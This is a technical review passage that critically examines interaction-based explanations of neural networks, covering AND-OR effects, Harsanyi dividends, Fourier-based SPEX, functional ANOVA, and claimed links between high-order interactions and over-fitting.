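The broadest test so far is in an August 2026 preprint from the same group, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. Zhang, Ren and Lou fitted AND-OR models to four image classifiers, to language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families, and to PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes made of points. Each input had ten variables, or nine for PointNet. The fitted model had to match the network's output on every masked version of an input to within 2% of the average change in score between a fully masked and an intact input. Effects larger than this tolerance counted as salient.

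Each input had 2,048 possible effects (1,024 for PointNet), of which an average of 10.2 to 79.1 were salient, depending on the model. This average stayed roughly stable across model sizes. With only the 100 largest effects and an added constant, the AND-OR model still accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the network's score across the masked inputs (R² = 0.997).

The effects had been fitted to these same masked inputs, so the R² measures how well they summarize the network's known outputs, not how well they predict new ones. It should also be compared with the R² of a model that has no interactions. In an independent study of a sentiment classifier, described below, single-word effects alone reached an R² of 0.83 on short reviews. If the networks in the preprint are similar, interactions account for about the remaining sixth of the variation.

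Zhang, Ren and Lou also try to explain why few effects are enough. They average the score over all masked inputs with exactly k variables visible, and impose two conditions on this average:

- Monotonicity: the average rises as k increases.
- Smoothness: the rise from one value of k to the next changes by at most C/n, where C is a constant.

Every salient effect is larger than the tolerance, so the number of salient effects cannot exceed the total absolute size of all effects divided by the tolerance. The two conditions restrict the sum of the effects at each order, but large positive and negative effects can cancel to give a small sum. The limit therefore also depends on η, the share of the total absolute size that remains after cancellation. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured η on their fitted effects rather than deriving it from the conditions, and found averages of 0.376 for language models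 and 0.247 for image classifiers.

Monotonicity and smoothness concern only n + 1 averages of the 2ⁿ scores. Adding x₁x₂(x₃ − x₄) to any network's score leaves these averages unchanged, because its two third-order effects cancel. A network could contain thousands of such effects and still meet both conditions. The proof therefore explains sparsity only for networks in which cancellation is already known to be limited.

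Ren and colleagues gave an earlier proof with a similar structure, but they also assumed that effects above some maximum order are zero. They tested it on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. On average, between 29 and 51 of the 1,024 dividends exceeded 5% of the largest one, while the theoretical limit averaged between 184 and 293. Monotonicity held for 85% to 90% of sentences. The sentences where it failed also had few large dividends, though more than the sentences where it held (66 against 30 in one model). The maximum order in this test was 9, so the extra assumption ruled out only the one effect that needs all ten words.

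Ren and colleagues list cases where sparsity fails. In tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, every variable changes the meaning of all the others. Periodic functions and large OR relationships also produce many dividends. Random noise in the outputs is a more practical concern. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores, so if the noise in each score is independent, the dividend's noise has 2ᵏ times the variance of a single score's noise. At order 10, its standard deviation is 32 times as large. A network that reacts erratically to masking can therefore appear to have strong high-order effects even if it uses no large groups of variables.

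### Transfer between samples

If a network recognises motorbikes by a fixed set of part combinations, the same groups of parts should be salient in many motorbikes. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested this on 50 faces with glasses from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. They divided each face into nine labelled parts, such as the nose and the left eye, and each motorbike into nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. The 100 groups that were most often salient accounted for 83.0% of the salient effects in an average face and 68.7% in an average motorbike.

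A random list of 100 from about 1,000 candidates would cover only about 10% of the salient effects, so the overlap is substantial. But 10% is too low a baseline if most salient effects are of low order. Nine variables have nine single effects, 36 AND pairs and 36 OR pairs, so a list of 100 can hold all 81. That list would cover most salient effects in any network that relied mainly on single parts and pairs, even if each face used different ones. It would be fairer to compare against random lists with the same mix of orders.

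The lists also came from the same samples they were used to cover, and the preprint describes no separate test set of faces or motorbikes. Each dataset contributed only one category. The measure counts a group as recurring whenever its effect is large, even if the effect raises the score in one sample and lowers it in another.

Zhang, Ren and Lou did require matching signs when they compared two pairs of language models. They found that the models in each pair shared many effects, especially those of single words and pairs of words. Some agreement was to be expected, because they had chosen next words that both models ranked as most likely.

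### Are these effects what a network has learned?

The evidence mostly suggests that the networks' simplicity is real rather than a product of a fitting method that rewards simplicity. Under any fitting method, matching a table of 1,024 random scores exactly would take about 1,024 effects, far more than 79. Ren and colleagues' results also support this because they concern dividends, which are calculated directly from a formula once the baseline is fixed. The fitting objective affects which effects appear, as in the example of the two adjectives, more than whether a short list exists.

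The choice of variables is a more serious limitation. For image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer's feature map (its grid of activations) into 25 blocks, used the ten with the highest average activation as variables, and left the other 15 visible throughout. Leaving part of the input always visible can make an effect look simpler than it is. If only variables 1 and 2 of the example game are studied and variables 3 and 4 are always present, the score becomes 6x₁x₂, so the fourth-order effect disappears and the pair seems to have an effect of 6. For text, the researchers picked meaningful phrases by hand, which hides any interaction between the words inside a phrase. We therefore cannot infer from low counts for ten selected variables how many effects a network uses across all its pixels or words.

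The sparsity of group effects also depends on the baseline. Suppose a network multiplies ten inputs, each equal to 1, so that its output is 1 when nothing is masked. With a baseline of 0, it has a single group effect, of order 10. With a baseline of 0.5, masking an input halves the output instead of reducing it to 0, and there are 1,023 group effects of equal size, one for every non-empty group of inputs.

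Group effects describe how the output responds to masking, not where anything happens inside the network. Zhang, Ren and Lou say that the effects belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons, and that AND-OR effects are not the only possible representation of what it computes. They also suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they recur across models. However, recurrence does not show that models share a mechanism, because any two networks with the same masked outputs have identical effects, even if their internal workings are entirely different. It is safer to regard the effects as a compact description of learned behaviour around one input.

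The same tools can be used to study a network's internal components by treating them as the players. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the units that move information between words, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the outputs of some heads to zero and used the model's accuracy on history questions as the score. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a larger share of the effects in later layers. Accounting for interactions also helped them choose which heads to remove with the least loss of accuracy.

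### Independent evidence from language models

Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, have looked for sparse interactions with a different method. Their paper *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the score with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. Each group of variables has a term that switches between +1 and −1 whenever one of its variables is masked or restored, and the coefficient is the weight of that term. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its Banzhaf interaction index.

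Kang and colleagues avoid estimating dividends directly because dividends can amplify small random variations in the output. These variations stay small in Fourier coefficients, since each coefficient is an average over all the scores. The same objection applies to the Shanghai group's approach. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice because of this amplification. They still consider dividends useful, and compute them from the estimated Fourier coefficients.

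SPEX searches for large coefficients without checking every group, so it can handle inputs of a thousand words. Kang and colleagues tested it on masked inputs not used for fitting, a stricter test than the one in the 2026 preprint. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX had an R² of 1.00, compared with 0.83 for LIME, a method that fits only single-word effects. SPEX's R² fell steadily as the reviews grew longer, to 0.71 for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, compared with 0.59 for LIME. On two question-answering tasks with a Llama model, SPEX's R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.87.

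A short list of interactions therefore helps at every length, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained in long reviews. Some of the unexplained variation may be due to the search, since the number of masked inputs grew only slowly with length. We cannot tell from these results whether long texts involve many more effects or effects that are harder to find.

In one case, human annotators judged that a question about a 128-sentence text could be answered from three of its sentences, and SPEX ranked the same three as the most important third-order group.

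Whether a function is sparse also depends on the kind of effect one counts. The example game has two non-zero dividends but 16 non-zero Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of its four variables. The parity function, which is +1 when an even number of variables are visible and −1 otherwise, has one non-zero Fourier coefficient but a non-zero dividend for every group of variables. The Berkeley results support the general idea that a language model's output often depends on relatively few combinations of inputs, but they do not confirm the particular AND and OR effects that the Shanghai group extracts.

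The same caution applies to a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups of variables with the largest Fourier coefficients and removed one variable at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. This let them find the important groups with about a tenth as many runs of the model, and about 200 coefficients were enough to describe the output. However, a single AND of four variables has equally large Fourier coefficients for all 16 subsets. The pattern can therefore arise even when smaller groups have no separate effects, and does not show that a network builds large combinations out of small ones.

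### Functional ANOVA

All the measures so far compare one input with a baseline. Functional ANOVA, which Lengerich and colleagues use, instead describes a function over a whole distribution of data. It splits the function F into components,

F(x) = constant + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …,

and gives larger groups only what smaller ones cannot explain. To ensure this, each component must be uncorrelated, over the data distribution, with every function of any smaller set of its own variables. The size of an effect is the variance of its component. Lengerich and colleagues call such effects pure interactions, and define their order as the number of variables in the group.

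How much of the product x₁x₂ counts as interaction depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product is a pure interaction. Each input averages zero, so knowing one of them doesn't change the expected product. If they are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, like pixel values, a larger x₁ raises the expected product. Single-variable effects then account for six sevenths of the variance, and the pure interaction, (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), accounts for one seventh.

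Correlation has a similar effect even when the means are zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The sum 0.4x₁² + 0.4x₂² − 0.3 contains no interaction, but it explains 64% of the variance of x₁x₂, leaving 36% as pure interaction. If the two inputs are always equal, the product is x₁² and no interaction is left. But with a baseline of 0, the Harsanyi dividend of the pair is x₁x₂ in all these cases.

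The two approaches sometimes agree. For independent inputs between 0 and 1, the pure interaction of their product equals the dividend with the mean, 0.5, as the baseline. In general, though, functional ANOVA requires knowing the data distribution instead of choosing a baseline. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this distribution is one of the central difficulties of machine learning, and they mainly use simulated data whose distribution they know.

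The components in a trained network can be measured by fitting decision trees to its outputs. Trees with one split are fitted first and capture the effects of single variables. Trees with two levels of splits then fit what remains and capture the effects of pairs, and deeper trees do the same for larger groups. The method was tested on networks trained to multiply one, two or three independent inputs. With 100 samples, it exaggerated the high-order effects because the simpler trees had not yet fitted everything they could. It became more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

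Neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so functional ANOVA can assign to single pixels much of what would be measured as interaction under masking. A network may therefore have strong third-order effects under one definition and weak ones under the other.

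## Do over-fitted networks show stronger or more complex interactions?

Over-fitting might make pairs of variables interact more strongly, or make more of the network's output depend on groups of many variables. The Shanghai group reports both effects. Its evidence for stronger pairwise interactions comes from one experiment with wrongly labelled images, and that for larger groups comes from several papers written between 2023 and 2026.

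### Mislabelled training images

To create training images that a network had clearly over-fitted, Zhang and colleagues' dropout study gave random wrong labels to 5% of the images and trained until the training loss was almost zero. No general rule links a picture of a 3 to the label 8, so a network that reproduces such a label must have memorised the image. Within the same network, they then compared the average strength of interactions between patches of a mislabelled image with that between patches of an ordinary image.

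The networks were ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers. They classified MNIST digits, ten categories of Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects) and the gender of faces in CelebA.

| Dataset | Ordinary images (×10⁻³) | Mislabelled images (×10⁻³) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.17 | 3.64 | 68% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.57 | 2.89 | 12% |
| CelebA | 6.46 | 11.7 | 81% |

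Interactions were stronger in the mislabelled images on all three datasets, but the size of the difference varied widely. Zhang and colleagues usually sample only 10 images and 80 pairs of patches, and they report these averages without error bars. The 12% difference on Tiny ImageNet could come from the choice of images.

Memorising wrong labels is also an unusual kind of over-fitting. Networks more often over-fit because a small training set contains chance patterns, even though every label is correct. For example, a watermark might happen to appear on most of the training pictures of horses. A network that relies on the watermark has over-fitted through a single variable, without any interaction. To memorise a mislabelled image, the network has to override strong evidence for the image's real class, which may take interactions that ordinary over-fitting does not need.

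The choice of comparison could also make the measured difference too small. The training sets for Tiny ImageNet and MNIST had only 500 to 600 images per class, so the network may have memorised many of the ordinary images too.

### Effects of the normalisation and the score

In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues normalised interactions by each image's own margin, which is the true-class softmax probability minus the mean probability of the other classes. A smaller margin alone would therefore make the mislabelled images show stronger interactions.

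Suppose a ten-class network gives ordinary images a probability of 0.999 for their training label, and mislabelled images a probability of 0.9. The margins are then about 0.999 and 0.889. If the raw interactions are equal, dividing by the margin makes those of the mislabelled images 12% stronger, which is the whole difference found on Tiny ImageNet. The average training loss would still be only about 0.006. For the same effect to explain the MNIST result, the mislabelled images would need an average probability of about 0.64. This is less plausible for labels that the network has memorised, although it would add only about 0.02 to the average loss.

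These figures assume that the "true class" of a mislabelled image is the label used in training. If it were the image's real class, the network would give that class a probability near 0, and the margin would be only about 0.11 in size. Dividing by the margin would then inflate the interactions about ninefold.

Using probabilities as the score could matter even more than the normalisation. The two patches from the earlier example each add 2 to the log odds of a class. On the probability scale, their Δf is −0.28 when the log odds start at 0, but only −0.013 if other patches have already raised the log odds to 4, so they seem to interact about 21 times as strongly when the network is unsure.

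An ordinary image with plenty of evidence for its class may keep a probability near 1 under most masks, while a memorised label may stop being the most probable class once a few patches are masked. The mislabelled images could then show stronger interactions only because masking changes their classification more easily. Repeating the measurement with log odds would help to test this explanation.

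### Wrong labels and the order of effects

Later studies used log odds or the output before the softmax, and measured group effects instead of pairwise interactions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, trained separate AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order effects and took longer to reach their final low-order effects.

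This experiment compares whole networks, so it addresses more directly whether over-fitted networks differ from others. But the averages cover all training images, including the mislabelled ones. If high-order effects were 68% stronger in mislabelled images, as pairwise interactions were on MNIST, then mislabelling 30% of the images would raise the average by 20% even if the effects in correctly labelled images stayed the same. A separate average for correctly labelled images would be more informative.

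Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, made such a separation. They mislabelled 0.17% of the training images, about 100 of MNIST's 60,000, and compared 100 mislabelled images with 100 ordinary ones. The networks used effects of much higher order for the mislabelled images than for the ordinary ones. This is better evidence than the pairwise experiment, because log odds and the output before the softmax don't level off near 1 as a probability does.

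High-order interactions on memorised images have two possible explanations. The network may recognise a memorised image by a combination of many patches, as a person would recognise a particular photograph rather than a type of object. Alternatively, its output may change erratically when parts of the image are missing, which also produces high-order effects even if no particular combination of patches matters.

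### Two phases of training

Label noise is artificial, so networks trained on correct labels are also worth examining. In their August 2026 preprint, Zhang, Ren and Lou followed VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, through 256 epochs (passes through the training data) on Tiny ImageNet. At various points, they extracted AND-OR effects from 200 validation images, one per category. Before over-fitting began, medium- and high-order effects shrank while low-order effects grew. Once over-fitting began, medium- and high-order effects grew steadily again.

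Zhang, Lin and colleagues described this pattern in 2024. They trained image classifiers on four datasets, BERT language models on film reviews, and a network called DGCNN on three-dimensional shapes, all for 512 epochs. Each input had ten variables. Every network started with mainly medium-order effects, lost most of its medium- and high-order effects in the first phase, and gained effects of gradually increasing order in the second phase.

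The starting distribution is what one would expect from an untrained network with random weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that if all group effects are random numbers of similar size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of possible groups of that size. With ten variables there are 10 single variables, 252 groups of five and one group of ten, so the total is largest in the middle. The resulting spindle shape reflects the number of groups rather than anything the network has learned.

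The link between the second phase and over-fitting holds partly by definition, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues set the boundary between the two phases at the epoch when the gap between training and test loss began to grow. The curves still provide some evidence for the link, since higher-order effects could have started to grow much earlier or much later. In most of the networks, the lowest-order effects dominated just before the boundary.

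Test accuracy can also rise while the loss gap grows. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that this happened during the second phase, when networks learned generalisable and over-fitted features at the same time. Part of the loss gap can come from excessive confidence. If the probability assigned to a misclassified test image's true class falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the number of errors stays the same. *Technical Report* (2025), on quantifying a network's power to generalise, gives a similar account of late training, in which newly learned effects are more complex and generalise less well, so the test loss keeps falling but begins to level off.

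The curves in the 2026 preprint show relative strengths. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided the strength at each order by an average over all orders to remove the large growth in output values during training. The medium-order curve can therefore rise without any new medium-order effects. For example, if low-order strength falls from 8 to 4 while medium-order strength stays at 2, the medium-order share rises from 20% to 33%.

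### Are medium-order effects the ones that fail to generalise?

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose a more specific link between order and over-fitting. They suggest that generalisable effects weaken as order increases, while non-generalisable effects are strongest at medium orders and weak at low and high orders. A network's overall distribution of interaction strength across orders would then be the sum of a declining curve and a spindle-shaped one.

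To test this, researchers trained VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on images, and BERT on film reviews. They measured interaction strength at each order when the gap between training and test loss began to grow, and again after the network had over-fitted. At the end of the first phase, when the gap was still close to zero, strength declined with order, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference between the two distributions was spindle-shaped.

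However, the difference is an absolute value, so both drops and rises in strength count as "newly emerged" effects. The spindle could also come from the number of groups at each order. If over-fitting changed every group effect by a similar amount, the total change would be about 25 times as large at order five as at order one, because there are 252 groups of five and 10 single variables.

Cheng and colleagues partly accept the second explanation. They cite earlier findings that the new effects behave like random noise on most training samples, because the network learned them to fit a few hard samples. In that case, the new medium-order effects in an ordinary image may be a side effect of memorising other images. They would be a sign of over-fitting, but not the memorised patterns themselves.

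### Why effects of higher order appear later

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* offers a mathematical explanation of the second phase. In its model, the network's weights contain noise that declines during training. This noise gives an effect of order k a variance proportional to 2ᵏσ², where σ² is the noise in a single masked score. Under the model's assumptions, the network at each stage of training has the group effects that best reproduce its final outputs despite this noise.

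The resulting regression shrinks effects towards zero, and shrinks high-order effects more. The full solution involves all groups at once, but the calculation for a single group, which balances two errors, shows why. Let w* be the final effect of a group of k variables and w its effect at an earlier stage.

1. The group is complete in only 1 of every 2ᵏ masked inputs, so the average error from using w instead of w* is (w* − w)²/2ᵏ.
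2. The noise adds an error of w² × 2ᵏσ², which grows with the size of w.
3. Minimising the sum of the two gives w = w*/(1 + 4ᵏσ²).

With noise of σ² = 0.01, a first-order effect reaches 96% of its final size, a third-order effect 61% and a sixth-order effect 2%. At σ² = 0.0001, the third-order effect reaches 99% and the sixth-order effect 71%. Higher-order effects therefore appear later as the noise declines.

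Ren, Xu and colleagues compared the model with AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN networks during the second phase, and found a close match at different epochs. This match was easier to achieve because they took the final effects from the fully trained network and chose one number, σ², at each epoch to give the best fit. The model then had to reproduce only the path to a known end point.

The model contains no test data. Ren, Xu and colleagues note that the final effects probably include over-fitted ones, but the derivation does not depend on whether the effects generalise. A network whose final effects were all valid would also learn them in order of increasing size. The theory may therefore explain why complex effects come late, but not why they should generalise badly.

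### Do high-order effects recur in new data?

More direct tests compare the effects in training data with those in other data. Zhou and colleagues averaged each group effect over the training images of a category, did the same for the test images, and calculated the Jaccard similarity between the two lists of averages. This is the sum of the smaller value in each pair divided by the sum of the larger value in each pair. For example, if two effects average 3 and 1 in training images and 2 and 2 in test images, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Positive and negative values count separately.

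They applied it to three networks trained on MNIST and to networks trained on census data and television news. Low-order effects were usually more similar between training and test data than high-order effects. Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with four networks on four image datasets and found that similarity fell steadily as order increased.

In the 2026 preprint, Zhang, Ren and Lou compared two networks instead. They split the Tiny ImageNet training set into two equal halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. They counted an effect in the first network as generalisable if the second network had an effect of the same sign for the same group of variables in the same input, and both effects exceeded the threshold for salience. Weighted by strength, more than 70% of first-order effects were generalisable, compared with 32.75% of sixth-order effects. Across all orders, the share was 42.7%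 for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. After eight epochs, most of the total effect strength came from first- and second-order effects, which already generalised well.

Zhang, Ren and Lou treat the second network's half of the data as test data, and describe all effects in that network as patterns that naturally generalise to that half. But the network trained on this half and could over-fit it too. Effects that appear in both networks are unlikely to come from chance patterns in one half of the images, though an effect that appears in only one may still be useful, because two networks can solve the same task in different ways.

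### Noise and thresholds

Both tests would show lower agreement at high orders even if the underlying effects were equally general at every order, because noise variance doubles with each additional variable.

The Jaccard similarity can fall with order because of measurement noise alone, even when every real effect generalises perfectly. Suppose the real effects are identical in training and test data and have the same bell-shaped spread at every order. Add independent noise to both sets of averages, with a variance that is 1% of that of the real effects at order one and doubles with each further order. The similarity is then 0.87 at order one, 0.48 at order six and 0.21 at order ten. Pure noise would give 0.17.

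In the comparison of two networks, noise also affects whether an effect passes the threshold. Suppose both networks have the same real effect, 1.5 times the threshold, and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.3 times the threshold at order one. The standard deviation would then be about 1.7 times the threshold at order six. The second network's measured effect would pass with the correct sign 95% of the time at order one but only 62% at order six. Noise would matter much less for effects far above the threshold, so the size of this problem depends on how many high-order effects are close to it.

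These examples use invented noise levels and show only that noise could produce a large part of the decline. A simple control would be to train two networks on the same half of the data from different random starting weights. If they also shared only about a third of their sixth-order effect, the low figure would reflect unstable networks or measurements more than a failure to generalise.

The 32.75% sharing at order six is still far above chance. Networks in the preprint averaged at most about 79 salient effects per input, out of 2,048 possible. If these effects were placed at random, about 2% of those in one network would match an effect of the same sign in another. The much higher observed share suggests that many high-order effects reflect something real in the images.

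### Sensitivity to small changes

Zhou and colleagues argue that high-order effects generalise weakly because they are sensitive to small changes in the input. When they added random noise to inputs, the variance of group effects rose roughly exponentially with order. They also made small adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead the network, and found that the proportion of salient effects that changed sign rose with order.

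Their theoretical argument uses a product of k variables, each equal to 1 in the original input. If each variable has independent noise with variance v, the product has a variance of (1 + v)ᵏ − 1. With v = 0.01, this is 0.010 for one variable and 0.062 for six, so the variance grows almost in proportion to k. The growth is clearly exponential only with larger noise or many more variables. The steeper growth in real networks may come more from adding and subtracting masked scores than from multiplying noisy inputs.

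Sensitivity could still cause poor generalisation, since new images differ from training images in many small ways. However, differences between photographs of the same kind of object are not random noise on each pixel. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover differences such as changes in texture and shape.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce the product of m of its ten inputs, each 0 or 1. It usually learned products of few inputs directly. For products of many inputs, it first learned incorrect low-order effects, then higher-order ones, and only gradually removed the mistakes. They see this as a reason why high-order effects generalise less well. But the training set contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no unseen inputs on which to test generalisation. Products of many inputs also equal 1 less often, in only 4 of the 1,024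 cases for eight inputs compared with 256 for two.

### Correlation and cause

The best reason to expect large groups to cause over-fitting is probably that each one occurs rarely. If ten features each appear independently in half of 5,000 training images, a particular pair occurs in about 1,250 images and a particular group of six in about 78, so the network has far fewer examples from which to learn the larger group's effect. The ten features also form 210 groups of six but only 45 pairs, which gives the larger groups more chances to match the labels by accident.

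This makes over-fitting through high-order effects more likely, but a network can over-fit without them. A linear model with 100 inputs and 50 training examples has no interactions, yet it can usually fit the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Conversely, a network that has learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones needs effects of every order, and it can have no generalisation gap.

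Work outside the Shanghai group also supports the idea that networks learn simple functions first. Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's early improvement. A linear classifier has only first-order effects before the softmax, so this is consistent with low-order interactions dominating early in training. However, they did not measure interactions, and their result concerns the order of learning, not whether the functions learned later generalise.

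Late in training, a network can still learn rules that generalise very well. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime number, in which neither number alone gives any information about the answer. The networks could fit their training examples long before they did well on new ones, where they eventually reached near-perfect accuracy. This is evidence that late learning is not always over-fitting. Because the interaction involved only two numbers, it is not evidence against a link between over-fitting and high-order interactions.

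It is also uncertain in the Shanghai experiments whether the interactions cause over-fitting or result from it. Wrong labels force a network to memorise, which may make its outputs less regular under masking, and this appears as stronger interactions. Longer training increases the order of the interactions, but it also increases the network's confidence, the size of its weights and its opportunity to memorise. In either case, the interactions could be a symptom of over-fitting, so reducing them would not necessarily improve performance on new data. A stronger test would change how much a network relies on large groups of inputs while keeping its data, labels and training time the same.

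## Networks trained to rely on small or large contexts

Deng and colleagues came close to running such a test in 2025. Without changing the data or labels, they altered the training of several networks so that pairs of inputs interacted mainly when few other inputs were present, or mainly when many were. Deng, Ren and colleagues had developed the method in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), after finding that ordinary networks favour some context sizes over others.

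### Weak interactions at middle context sizes

Both studies compared context sizes within a network by averaging |I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j)| over pairs and inputs at each size m, then dividing by the mean over all sizes. The resulting curve was U-shaped, with strong interactions when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other variables were present, and weak interactions when about half were present.

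The 2021 study covered convolutional image classifiers and small networks for tabular census and television data. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional shapes and four language models, including BERT. The pattern had appeared by the tenth epoch of training and hardly changed afterwards.

The earlier dropout study by Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern, with small contexts accounting for most of the interaction strength in VGG-11 and VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. But it measured interactions between hidden activations, while the later studies measured them between image patches. Its highest band of context sizes also covered the top fifth of the range, which would dilute a rise confined to the top tenth. The findings agree about small contexts, and these differences in measurement may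 explain their apparent conflict over large ones.

The weak middle could also come partly from averaging. For images, Deng and colleagues sampled 100 contexts for each pair at each size. With 256 patches, however, only one context has size 0 and only one has size 254, so the strength at each end is |Δf| in a single context. If Δf varied independently between contexts, with a mean of zero and the same spread at every size, the estimated strength at every size in between would be a tenth of that at the ends, even though the pair interacted just as strongly at those sizes.

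Real contexts are not independent. Two contexts that each contain 95% of the patches share most of them, so their values of Δf should be similar and cancel less. This would make the sides of the U more gradual. In 2025, Deng and colleagues wrote that joint effects at middle sizes fluctuate strongly with the context. Averaging |Δf| instead of Δf would show whether these interactions are weak or just vary from one context to another.

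### A theorem about learning strength

Both papers offer a four-step mathematical explanation of the U. It concerns the learning strength F(m), the typical size of the change in a network's weights that comes from one pair's interaction at context size m during a training step.

1. Each training update splits in the same way as the score, into single-variable effects and the I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), where context size m has weight (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)).
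2. The gradient of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it, is the average of the gradients of Δf in the C(n−2, m) contexts of that size.
3. Assume that these gradients have a mean of zero, the same variance at every context size, and no dependence on each other. Averaging K of them then shrinks their typical size by a factor of √K.
4. Multiplying by the weight from step 1 gives

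F(m) ∝ (n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m).

For ten variables, the formula gives these values relative to the empty context:

| Context size m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Learning strength | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The predicted curve falls steeply and then barely recovers, and no choice of n makes both ends high with a dip between them. The last value is always 1/(n − 1), because there is only one full context and the numerator has dropped to 1. With six variables or fewer, the curve never rises. With 256 patches, the last value is 0.004 and the middle of the curve is around 10⁻³⁸, far too small for sampling to detect.

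Deng and colleagues report that the formula closely matches measured curves after they replace n with a much smaller effective number of variables. They justify this by arguing that networks learn highly redundant features. The theorem doesn't determine the effective number, so adjusting it to fit a curve is a much weaker test than predicting the curve from the 256 patches.

The data also seem to matter, although the formula contains only n and m and would give the same curve for any task. In 2021, Deng and colleagues noticed that large-context interactions were stronger in the networks for tabular data than in those for images. They suggested that classifying tabular data depends more on such interactions, which is plausible.

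### The assumptions about gradients

Deng and colleagues checked the zero-mean assumption on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. They took gradients with respect to the first layer's weights and projected them onto the gradients' five main directions, using 5%, 50% and 95% of the patches as context. The means of these projections were close to zero compared with their spread.

The spread grew with context size. Along the first direction, after 40 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.40 for small contexts, 0.87 for middle ones and 1.55 for large ones. The paper considered this growth negligible next to the huge differences in the number of contexts, which would be true for 256 patches but not for a small effective number of patches. In the ten-variable example, the formula rises by a factor of 1.9 from m = 5 to m = 8, and the measured spread rose by a factor of 1.8 between middle and large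 contexts. Changes in the gradients could therefore matter as much as the mechanism in the theorem.

Independence is a stronger assumption. For example, a network might compute f = w·x₁x₂, with a single weight w and both inputs equal to 1. Δf for the two inputs is then w in every context, so its gradient is always 1, and averaging over any number of contexts still gives 1. Such cases can occur even when the mean over many pairs is zero, because one pair may have a constant positive gradient and another a constant negative one.

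The theorem thus describes interactions that change unpredictably with the context. It does not show that networks have trouble learning a stable interaction when half the input is present.

### Losses that favour some context sizes

To control context size during training, Deng and colleagues built a signal from pairs of masked inputs. They choose two fractions, r₁ and r₂, with r₁ smaller than r₂. They then draw a random set S₁ containing a fraction r₁ of the variables and enlarge it at random to a set S₂ containing a fraction r₂. The signal is

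Δu(r₁, r₂) = average of [ f(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) × f(S₁) ].

Single-variable effects grow in proportion to the number of visible variables, so multiplying the smaller set's score by r₂/r₁ makes them cancel, leaving the interactions and a constant.

In the example game f = 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃x₄, if r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 1, S₂ is the whole input and has a score of 6. S₁ is one of six pairs. The pair {1,2} scores 2 and the others score 0, so the average is 1/3. Δu is therefore 6 − 2 × 1/3 = 5.33. Interactions at context size 2 contribute 4.33 of this, and smaller contexts contribute the remaining 1.

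Interactions at all context sizes below r₂n contribute to Δu, with weights that peak near r₁n. Deng and colleagues (2025) describe Δu as isolating the range from r₁n to r₂n, but their own formula also gives weight to smaller contexts. With ten variables, r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7, context sizes 0, 1 and 2 receive 57% of the total weight.

Training computes Δu separately for each class, turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, and then uses the signal in one of two ways.

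- The encouraging loss, L⁺, is the usual classification error, except that the prediction comes from Δu. It falls when Δu alone is enough to identify the class.
- The suppressing loss, L⁻, falls as the prediction from Δu becomes more uncertain, and is lowest when every class has the same probability.

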